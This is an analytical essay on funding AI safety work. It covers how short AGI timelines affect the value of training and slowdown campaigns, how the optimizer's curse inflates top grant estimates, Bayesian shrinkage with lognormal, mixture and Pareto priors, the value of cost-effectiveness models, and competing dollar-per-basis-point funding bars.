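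The price of AI labour is a serious problem for small funders. By the end of August, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were using over $7,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, $100,000 lasts about two weeks. AI companies may also run so many AI researchers that ten more research years would add almost nothing, unless donors pay for safety work that the companies neglect.

### Quick projects, policy or training

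*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues that most people in AI safety without technical jobs are working on plans that will pay off too late. Jurkovic proposes that they try to bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, by persuading AI companies directly or by lobbying California's government. If a major AI incident happens, they could also lobby Congress or the president. For technical people outside the companies, Jurkovic favours measuring how fast AI is progressing and investigating incidents. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on making early automated researchers safe, in case no slowdown comes.

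The closing-window model gives this view some support, because a successful slowdown makes other work more valuable. If a law lowered the yearly chance of closing from 20% to 15%, each trainee's value would rise from 2.3 to 3.3 present research years. With 1,000 trainees, the law would add about 1,000 present research years, so a campaign with a one in 1,000 chance of passing it would be worth about one, the same as the one-year project. The argument is weakest on the chance of success, which may be very low if the campaign has only a year.

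Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027, and worries that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date. That is a good reason to keep funding some training. On Erdil's forecast, a funder who moved all their funding into one-year campaigns would pass up trainees worth nearly seven present research years each.

Funders can also shorten the training. In late 2026, the organisers of one programme for founders of AI safety organisations decided to launch about a week after receiving funding. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) reports that the programme recruited 30 people for a two-week course. Nobody knows yet whether the course works. But if the window has a 50% chance of closing each year, a ten-year career that starts now is worth eight times as much as one that starts in three years, so a short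 course could be much less effective than a long one and still be the better grant.

Short timelines also increase the expected value lost when a funder delays. If the window for useful work has a 20% chance of closing each year, taking six months longer to approve a project cuts its expected value by about 11%. If the yearly chance is 50%, the same delay cuts it by about 29%. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money for AI safety might take years to reach projects because grantmakers are in short supply.

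Funders' public reasoning about timelines is often much less specific than these calculations. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and gave this as a reason to prepare immediately. If the date were fixed at ten years away, the trainee would still have seven useful years, so that forecast supports training as well as quick research.

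The money available for grants also depends on timelines, because many AI safety donors hold large stakes in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter leaned above Claude's estimate of 10%, and another suggested that a crash might not matter much because funding would be worth much less then. But the closing-window model suggests that funding for training would be worth more, because a crash would probably slow AI development and make each trainee more valuable. Donors would have less money to pay for training at the same time. A donor who finds this convincing could sell some AI shares now and keep the money in case of a crash.

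## Why the highest estimates are usually too high

A funder that estimates the value of every grant in a round will normally pay for the ones with the highest estimates. Those grants will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if the funder's estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimates favours grants that the funder happened to overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Similarly, the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

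### Ten grants of equal value

Take ten grants with exactly the same true value, and suppose the error in each estimate follows a bell curve centred on zero. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so the top estimate overshoots by about one and a half standard deviations of the error. The overshoot grows with the number of options:

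| Number of equal options | Average overshoot of the top estimate, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

For AI safety grants, one standard deviation of error in the estimates could easily be a factor of ten. If ten grants all really cost $50 million per basis point, the best of them would then typically appear to cost about $1.5 million per basis point, well below the $5.4 million at which Sempere thinks a funder should give eagerly.

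The overshoot is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The option with the highest estimate was the best one 73% of the time, and its value was overestimated by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figures were 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

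The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, that option is still the best choice, and the mistake is to expect it to be worth as much as estimated. If a funder makes that mistake, some grants will clear its funding bar only by luck, and it may spend money this year that would do more good later.

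### Moving an estimate towards the typical value

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the funder would have expected before seeing the estimate. Suppose the true values of grants follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *P*, and an estimate *y* has a normal error with variance *E*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value *v* is then proportional to the product of two bell curves, one centred on *m* and the other on *y*. The product is highest where the two pulls balance:

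*(v − m) ÷ P = (y − v) ÷ E*

Solving for *v* gives the corrected estimate:

*v = m + [P ÷ (P + E)] × (y − m)*

The estimate therefore moves a fraction *P* ÷ (*P* + *E*) of the way from the prior mean to the measured value, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. (The product is a bell curve, so its peak is also its mean.) Estimates of many grants have a total variance of *P* + *E*, and only *P* comes from real differences between the grants. In the example of ten equal grants, *P* is zero, so the correction moves all ten estimates to the same value.

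Errors in grant models mostly multiply, so it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log base 10, so 90% of grants are within a factor of 6.6 of the typical one. Suppose also that the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the same scale, so 90% of estimates are within a factor of 44 of the truth. The fraction is then 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.2.

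If a grant is estimated at 100 times the typical value, the base-10 logarithm of that estimate is 2. The correction reduces this to 0.4, or about 2.5 times the typical value. The grant is probably better than most, but the chance that it is worth at least 100 times the typical value is only about 1 in 6,000.

The figure of 2.5 is a median, and the corrected mean is about 4.3 times the typical value. Since the average grant is worth 1.9 times the typical one, this grant is a little more than twice as good as average.

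Simulation without a prior makes the problem worse. If a modeller enters 100 as the median and uses the same error as the range, the mean is about 1,400 times the typical value. A wider range raises this mean, but with the prior in this example, a noisier estimate makes the grant look worse. Ranges are still useful, because their width is one way to estimate *E*. Sempere's *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* (2022) gives this as one reason for GiveWell to use ranges, and *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* makes the same argument.

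### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Karnofsky made a closely related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiplied several rough guesses and took the product as a donation's value because they considered it as likely to be too low as too high. Such donors give a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement. They also have little reason to investigate a claim that already looks excellent, even though investigation would help most then.

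His everyday example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, formalised this intuition by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. Under this rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. A modeller can use the same method to estimate an applicant's chance of success, by adding imaginary average projects to the applicant's record.

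Karnofsky also considered extravagant claims. Suppose experience suggests that an action's value is usually near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims a value of *X* with an error as large as *X*. The claim is then multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 + *X*²), which gives a corrected value of *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²). The corrected value is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. A donor who cuts a huge claim by 99.99% "to be conservative" may therefore still be overvaluing it.

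This result holds only if the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error stays the same size, a higher estimate always gives a higher corrected value. A funder therefore can't dismiss an estimate just because it is high, and has to ask how the modeller reached it.

Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. Neither he nor Karnofsky recommended routinely putting numbers into the formula. Karnofsky thought a formal prior would leave out most of what he knew and could be less accurate than his intuition. Amodei thought measuring all the formula's inputs was too error-prone, and saw the formula mainly as a way to show that raw estimates mislead. Another commenter replied that intuition is often insensitive to differences of several orders of magnitude, which matter most in choosing between charities.

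Karnofsky advised demanding more evidence for larger requests and trusting conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. He developed the second point in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. In the formula, if four independent estimates all put a grant at 100 times the typical value, the error variance of their average is 0.25 instead of 1, so the fraction rises to 0.5 and the corrected median to 10 times the typical value. Four models that all rely on the same guess about AI risk would help much less.

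### How GiveWell makes the correction

GiveWell now corrects the inputs of its models instead of the final result, and *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes how much of each measured effect GiveWell counts. One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by about 10%. No other study has replicated this, and the effect on schooling was too small to explain it, so GiveWell counts only 13% of the gain. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements and, because the evidence is stronger, nearly all of the effect of preventive malaria drugs.

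Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell prize for criticising its methods, recommended that GiveWell instead simulate each programme's cost-effectiveness and rank programmes by a pessimistic result, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell answered that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since it had already reduced their inputs. A fixed percentile can also correct too little. For the grant estimated at 100 times the typical value, the 20th percentile of the uncorrected range is still about 14 times, compared with a corrected median of 2.5 times.

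GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because its staff have better intuitions about a single quantity, such as the effect of deworming on income, than about dollars per unit of good. If a final result looks implausible, they look for the input responsible, but they have missed some faulty inputs. For example, GiveWell had reduced the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad because of insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The difference probably came mostly from noisy tests, and it may have moved money away from Chad.

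GiveWell admits that it cannot tell whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, doubts that adjusting each programme separately fully corrects for the bias created by then choosing the programmes with the highest estimates. In principle it can, if each adjusted figure is the best estimate given everything GiveWell knows, but people who make dozens of informal adjustments are unlikely to achieve that every time.

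AI safety modellers face the same question about double counting, and it is harder for them because most of their inputs are judgements. Neyman's lower figure was that giving to Alex Bores was about ten times as good as giving to standard AI safety charities. If this was a raw estimate with a typical error of a factor of ten, the correction in the example cuts the advantage to a factor of 1.6. If Neyman had already allowed for how rarely a donation is that much better, a second correction would count the same doubt twice. Modellers could make this easier to judge by writing down what they expect a grant to be worth before they build the model.

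### Nobody knows the right prior

The correction needs two numbers that no AI safety funder has measured, the spread of true values and the size of the errors. The answer depends heavily on both. This is what happens to the grant estimated at 100 times the typical value if the error stays at 1.0 and only the prior changes:

| Standard deviation of true values, in log base 10 | Fraction | Corrected median, as a multiple of the typical value |
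|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 10 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 40 |

People also disagree about where the prior should be centred. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, took a published estimate that one kind of health charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that this kind was among the best 5%. The typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differed by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000. Karnofsky himself wasn't sure whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. Even BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews. Karnofsky believed that the site had once added more, and that obscure beers overtook the famous ones when it cut the number.

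Somebody who takes an estimate literally, without combining it with a prior, is in effect using an infinitely wide prior. Under that prior, a grant worth a trillion times the typical one is as plausible as an ordinary grant, which no funder believes.

A funder could also estimate how much of the variation in its estimates is error by having two people independently estimate the same grants. The variance of the difference between the logarithms of their estimates is twice the error variance, so a variance of 2 implies an error variance of 1. If the logarithms of one person's estimates have a variance of 1.25 across grants, the remaining 0.25 comes from real differences, which gives the standard deviation of 0.5 in the example. With 50 grants, the standard error of that 0.25 would be roughly 0.2, so the method needs several hundred grants. It also counts any mistake that both people make about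 the same grant as a real difference, and therefore corrects too little.

### Priors that leave room for hits

The shape of the prior matters as much as its width. Karnofsky's illustrations used bell curves. If grant values followed a bell curve centred on zero, a grant 100 times as good as one that just makes the top 10% would be 128 standard deviations above the average. No evidence could persuade a funder with this prior that such a grant existed, because a hoax or a mistake would always be more likely. Yet eradicating smallpox did vastly more good per dollar than most spending, and hits-based giving depends on finding projects like it.

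A lognormal prior is less extreme, but under the one in the example, only about one grant in 30,000 is worth at least 100 times as much as the typical grant. The philosopher Toby Ord, who agreed with Karnofsky that estimates need adjusting, objected that the cost-effectiveness of health programmes isn't lognormally distributed either. Some programmes do harm, and others save as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness infinite.

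Suppose instead that 99% of grants follow the original prior and 1% are exceptional, with values centred on 100 times the typical one. An exceptional grant is about five times as likely as an ordinary one to receive an estimate of 100, so this estimate raises the chance that the grant is exceptional from 1% to about 5%. Grants with this estimate have a mean value of 170 times the typical one if they are exceptional and 4.3 times if they are ordinary. Weighting these means by their probabilities gives a corrected mean of about 12 times the typical value.

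| Share of exceptional grants in the prior | Chance that this grant is exceptional | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 5% | 2.7 | 12 |
| 5% | 21% | 3.5 | 39 |

The median hardly changes across the first three rows, but the mean nearly triples. A funder who believes in hits should therefore shrink its estimates less than one who doesn't. In every row, though, the grant is still worth far less than 100 times the typical value.

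Dickens's *On Priors* considers two long-tailed priors, the lognormal and the Pareto distribution. In one Pareto distribution, grants above any given value are ten times as common as grants above ten times that value. For the estimate of 100, this prior gives a corrected median of 2.4, almost the same as the lognormal. For an estimate of one million times the typical value, it gives about 5,000, compared with 16 under the lognormal. The Pareto correction divides all very high estimates by roughly the same number, here about 200, while the lognormal correction divides higher estimates by larger numbers. The choice of prior therefore matters most for estimates that are very high because the stakes are enormous, which are common in work on existential risk.

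### Doubts about putting numbers on ignorance

Chris Smith, who was mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for most of his two and a half years there, argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the correction is usually unworkable for the kinds of giving where people need it most. It suits an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of how the same projects turned out. Philanthropists rarely have either, and they often fund untried work.

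Smith doesn't think people can fill the gap with a guess, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". As an example, he tries to estimate the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A correction based on such numbers looks rigorous, but small changes of mood could alter the result a hundredfold. Smith also questions whether Karnofsky's intuitive method is Bayesian, as Karnofsky describes it, because anyone who really had a prior in mind could draw it and do the calculation.

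Chris Smith argues that people can act without turning all their uncertainty into a credence. He is disputing the usual Bayesian reply, which he quotes from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Smith is right that a funder can choose a grant without assigning probabilities, but he also accepts that the optimizer's curse affects informal judgement. Giving up the Bayesian formula doesn't remove the bias, because a grantmaker who funds the applications that feel most exciting will also tend to pick those they have overrated. Still, Muehlhauser underestimated the practical difficulty of the Bayesian solution when he called it "straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

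Smith suggests looking for projects that seem good under several models, asking experts who think in different ways, and funding work whose results people can observe. A funder who cannot defend one prior can also try several. The grant estimated at 100 times the typical value had a corrected median between 1.3 and 40 times that value. If the funding bar is at the typical value, the median is above it under every prior in the table. If the bar is at five times the typical value, the decision depends on the prior, and a second independent estimate may be worth getting.

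### Which rankings change

If every estimate has the same error and the same prior, the correction shrinks them all by the same fraction and doesn't change their order. A fund comparing 50 similar applications from independent researchers can therefore keep its ranking, but should expect less from the top applications than it estimated. In the example, the 6,000-to-one gap between the Center for AI Safety's training programmes would shrink to about six to one, with the conference social still first.

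Correcting the estimates can change their order when some are noisier than others. titotal simulated a choice between 15 well-evidenced projects and 15 speculative ones that were equally good on average but whose estimates had errors four times as large. Picking the highest estimate selected a speculative project 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Considering only the well-evidenced projects saved nearly twice as many lives. The true values had a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50 for well-evidenced projects and 200 for speculative ones, so the correction keeps 80% of a well-evidenced estimate but only 20% of a speculative one.

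A commenter on Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the curse affects comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, because estimates for AI safety are so much less certain. But titotal's simulation assumed that both kinds of project vary equally in true value. If AI safety grants also vary more in true value, their estimates should be shrunk less. If true values and errors are both four times as spread out, the fraction to shrink by doesn't change. One reader of titotal's post thought that causes differ so much in true value that other mistakes matter more than the curse.

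Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving commented that the optimizer's curse was an issue there too. It is one reason he still divides money among several worldviews instead of giving everything to the cause with the highest estimate. titotal found hardly any discussion of the problem by charity evaluators other than GiveWell, and none about Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes.

For a single AI safety funder, the hardest case is choosing between a very high, rough estimate and a more modest, reliable one. Suppose a policy campaign is estimated at 100 times the typical value, with an error of 1.0, and a research project at 10 times the typical value, with an error of 0.3. Under the original lognormal prior, the project has both a higher corrected median than the campaign (5.4 against 2.5) and a higher corrected mean (6.5 against 4.3).

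If 1% of grants are exceptional, the project still has the higher median, but the campaign's mean rises to 12 while the project's stays below 7. A funder maximising expected value should then choose the campaign. The two means are equal when about one grant in 360 is exceptional. Sempere's review of 23 grants is too small to show whether exceptional grants in AI safety are more or less common than that.

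## How much a model should move the decision

A funder can benefit from a model without believing its exact result. If using the model leads the funder to make a good grant they would have turned down, or to reject a bad one they would have made, they can weigh that gain against the hours spent on the model. If no possible result would change the decision, even a very accurate model is a waste of time.

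### What a model is worth

Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 30% chance of being worth three times its cost and is otherwise worth nothing. "Worth" here means the amount of money that would do the same good at the funding bar. The grant's expected value is 0.3 × $300,000 = $90,000, so without more information the funder should reject it.

Now suppose that the model has a 50% chance of rating the grant as good if it is good, and no chance if it is bad. There is then a 15% chance that the model leads the funder to approve the grant and gain $200,000 more than it spends. The model is therefore worth 0.15 × $200,000 = $30,000 of money at the bar. If it also rated 10% of bad grants as good, its value would fall to $23,000, and at 43% its value would fall to zero.

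The same model, with no false alarms, is worth most when the decision is close:

| Chance that the grant is good | Decision without a model | Value of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reject | $5,000 |
| 30% | Reject | $30,000 |
| 40% | Fund | $20,000 |
| 60% | Fund | $0 |

In the last row, the grant still has a 43% chance of being good after a disappointing result. The funder needs only a one in three chance, so it makes the grant either way.

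To compare these figures with a grantmaker's time, a funder needs to put a dollar value on an hour of it. Stein-Perlman guesses that a year of one safety researcher's work is worth about $10 million of marginal money, or roughly $5,000 an hour. A grantmaker's time may be worth about as much, since finding just one $1 million project a year that is ten times as good as the bar adds $9 million.

At that price, the funder could spend up to six hours on the $100,000 grant's model, so Gooen's two to three hours per model would be well worth it. For a $10 million grant with the same odds, the model would be worth $3 million. For a $5,000 grant, it would be worth $1,500, which buys 18 minutes, so even a half-hour model drafted with AI would cost more than it gained. The illustrative numbers in *My cost-effectiveness unit* imply a price nearer $1,000 an hour, which would allow an hour and a half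 for the $5,000 grant. A funder of small grants can also build one model for 50 similar applications.

A half-hour model costs $2,500 at the higher price. If each useful change to a decision gains $200,000, at least one in 80 models has to produce such a change for the modeling to break even. For the $5,000 grants, the required share is one in four.

In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Zhang (posting as Linch, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of borderline grant. Some would turn out slightly above or slightly below the bar. Others could be very good or very harmful, and the grantmaker can't tell which. If a $100,000 grant is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 1.1 times its cost, learning the true value before deciding is worth only $5,000. If the grant is equally likely to do good worth three times its cost or harm equal to its cost, learning the outcome beforehand is worth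 $100,000. Zhang thinks most borderline grants are of the first kind, and that more investigation rarely clarifies the second. This is a good argument against modelling every application, but a weaker one against modelling a large grant that might do harm.

### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

All of this assumes the funder knows its bar, the most it will pay per basis point. People often confuse the bar with what a basis point is worth, as Sempere suspected.

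Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. A reduction of one basis point is then worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the whole US population. That may be a sensible limit for a government, but a foundation that used it as a funding threshold would approve almost anything helpful and run out of money before it reached the best projects. If a funder can buy a basis point elsewhere for $50 million, it should refuse to pay $60 million, even though both prices are far below $340 billion.

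The published figures differ by a factor of about 3,700, largely because people chose them for different purposes:

| Figure | Dollars per basis point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, about 2020 | $20 billion | A cautious floor for what long-term giving could achieve |
| Sempere's upper threshold | $3 billion | Reject anything more expensive |
| Zhang, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | A sliding scale for grants |
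| Stein-Perlman, 2026 | About $83 million | A unit for comparing donations |
| Sempere's lower threshold | $5.4 million | Fund anything cheaper eagerly |

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could absorb all its money and still do a lot of good. Its figure of $20 billion per basis point came from research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and its staff thought that work on AI was more cost-effective. A commenter in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) calculated that this is about $25,000 for each life saved among people alive today, roughly five times what a good malaria charity needs to save a life. Spending at that rate therefore does more good than spending on global health only if future generations count for a lot, and the figure was never a standard for AI grants.

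Zhang answered in the same thread with a scale, starting from one unnamed project that people had come to consider worth funding. Zhang would fund projects at $100 million per basis point if the estimate was resilient, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $300 million. At $1 billion, Zhang would pay only for research and seed funding, and at well above $10 billion, Zhang opposed funding.

A reader asked whether the same standard would apply to spending $100,000 to reduce risk by 0.00001%, the numbers in the simplest version of the invented $100,000 grant. Zhang said yes, but didn't know how anyone could robustly estimate such a small effect, and said that finding and evaluating the project would also take expensive time. In 2022 Zhang added that the numbers were off-the-cuff, that the true cost of reducing risk was more likely to be higher than lower, and that large decisions shouldn't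 rest on them.

Sempere's lower threshold of $5.4 million is probably too strict by now. It rises in proportion to the field's money, which he assumed was $3 billion to $15 billion, so it would be $54 million if the field had ten times as much. The Next Web (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health, and that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion.

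The newest figure comes from Stein-Perlman, whose unit is a 1% improvement in the expected value of the future for $5 billion. If there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover that would make the future worthless, this equals about $83 million per basis point. He chose the unit so that many decent opportunities would score between 1 and 20, which corresponds to a cost of about $83 million down to $4 million per basis point. The $83 million figure is nominally close to Zhang's $100 million, but Stein-Perlman suggests that a 2021 dollar may have been worth four 2026 dollars to this field. Zhang's bar would then be about $400 million today, and Stein-Perlman's standard would be much stricter.

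At $38 million per basis point, the invented grant passes Zhang's bar and scores about 2 on Stein-Perlman's scale, but costs seven times Sempere's lower threshold. A funder should therefore choose its bar before it sees the result, and check whether that bar describes average or marginal spending. Stein-Perlman thinks average cost-effectiveness is usually 1.5 to 50 times as good as marginal. If the AI safety community's average is $7 million per basis point, as Sempere estimates, the next basis point could cost anywhere from about $10 million to $350 million.

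Bars in other units have the same problem. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* collected 50 usable answers from people with experience in AI alignment or grantmaking. The median respondent valued one more technical researcher as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker, which the survey rounded to $100,000. A commenter noted that adding a place at MATS costs only a quarter or a fifth of the rounded figure. But the survey asked about a typical graduate, and another commenter replied that the next person admitted would probably be weaker, which would make the extra place worth less than this comparison suggests.

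### Checks before acting on a model

The quickest check is to change each input until the decision flips. With a bar of $100 million per basis point, the invented grant's decision flips here:

| Input | Estimate | Funder would reject below |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 7.5% |
| Counterfactual share | 50% | 19% |
| Average risk reduction on success | 0.027 basis points | 0.010 basis points |

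The funder can compare the first limit with base rates and ask other donors about the second. It has no such evidence for the third, and 0.010 is the modeller's median, so the decision depends on the long tail. Changing one input at a time can also make the grant look safer than it is. If the chance of success is 12% and the counterfactual share is 30%, neither crosses its limit, but together they raise the cost to $104 million.

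An error's size matters less than its direction. Correcting the 33-fold error in Hazem's career calculator, for example, would only have strengthened its conclusion.

When comparing two grants, a funder also has to decide how big a difference to take seriously. Stein-Perlman imagines estimating each grant's value by multiplying four independent inputs, each with a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate. The 50% range is then a factor of 1.7 for each grant's value and 2.1 for the ratio between two grants. A grant that looks 2.1 times as good as another therefore has a 75% chance of being better. But 1.3 is very optimistic for AI risk. Dickens's range for the price of one percentage point in the Bores race was closer to a factor of 3. If all four inputs were that uncertain, a grant would have to look about 22 times as good to have a 75% chance of being better.

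A second model helps most if its author hasn't seen the first. Dickens, however, built his from Neyman's. Two people can write separate models in an hour and then compare them, though they should expect to disagree. When Sempere asked six researchers and forecasters to value pieces of research by comparing them in pairs, they disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted themselves.

Other funders' decisions are also evidence. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* warns that a grant often depends on one funder because everyone else has turned it down, perhaps for a good reason. Suppose other funders would have backed 60% of good projects like the $100,000 one but only 20% of bad ones. If none of them has backed this one, its chance of being good falls from 30% to 18%. Stein-Perlman suggests asking the funders who passed why they did, which may take one phone call.

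Checking a model takes time, and some opportunities become less valuable during the delay. In December 2025, Neyman expected donations to Bores to be almost half as effective after the end of the month. A donor who spent January improving the model would have needed to learn a great deal to make up for the lost effectiveness.

The last check is to write down forecasts that somebody can score later. Open Philanthropy sets measurable targets for some grants but judges others over a long horizon. Stein-Perlman says evaluating a past grant is often no easier than evaluating an application. A forecast such as "a 40% chance that an AI developer is using the tool by the end of 2028" is much easier to score. People can forecast judgements of value too. Forecasters did so on a public platform in the small experiment *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects*, and the organisers could identify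 the most accurate forecasters.

### When the model and the grantmaker disagree

Suppose a grantmaker thinks a project is worth half the bar, and a model's estimate is eight times the bar. If the two estimates are independent and equally reliable, a reasonable compromise is their geometric mean, which is twice the bar, and the funder should make the grant. If the model's typical error is twice the grantmaker's on a logarithmic scale, the model should get a fifth of the weight. The combined estimate is then 0.87 times the bar, and the funder should reject the project. In this example, the funder should make the grant only if the model's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the grantmaker's. Nobody has measured either error, and the three views amount to different guesses about them.

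A committed modeller would look for the input that explains the gap. If the grantmaker doubts the applicant, the modeller would ask what chance of success those doubts imply. Lowering the chance of success from 40% to 2.5% would explain the whole gap. If the grantmaker finds 2.5% absurdly low and can't name another input to change, the modeller would fund the project.

Someone who puts judgement first would respond to the result by spending another few hours on the application, perhaps asking a specialist or comparing it with a familiar grant. If their doubts remained, they would reject it, even if they couldn't quantify them. A sceptic would treat the model as one weak argument among several and wouldn't make the grant unless other evidence also supported it, especially if the project could do harm that the model omits.

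Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested in the discussion Trazzi started that an estimate is useful only if it states the worldview behind it. Doing so could settle some of these disputes. If the model assumes that AI will take decades and the grantmaker expects it in two years, the grantmaker and the modeler should argue about timelines before they argue about the applicant.

The opposite conflict, in which the grantmaker favors a project that the model rates poorly, is easier to resolve when the project falls below the bar even with generous inputs. Suppose a project costs $2 million and nobody involved thinks it could reduce risk by more than 0.0005 basis points. Even if it were certain to succeed and nobody else would fund it, it would cost at least $4 billion per basis point, which is above Sempere's upper threshold. On all three views, the grantmaker should then reject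 the project unless they can point to a benefit that the model leaves out. If the model puts the project only slightly below the bar, its errors are far too large to justify overruling a well-informed grantmaker.

Funders could test whether the grantmaker's forecasts or the models' are more accurate by recording the grantmaker's forecast for each project before anyone builds a model, then the model's forecast, and then the result. Suppose the grantmaker typically gives disputed projects a 20% chance of reaching a milestone and the models give them 40%. If one of these figures is right, about two dozen results would typically favour it by a likelihood ratio of ten to one. If neither set of forecasts is more accurate than the base rate, the sceptic has a strong case against both.

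But only funded projects produce results, so a funder that always sided with its grantmakers would never learn how the projects they rejected would have done. When the model and the grantmakers disagree about a modest grant with little risk of harm, the funder could decide by coin toss. It would then fund about half of these projects, so it would need about 50 disagreements to get results from 25 projects. At ten disagreements a year, that would take five years.
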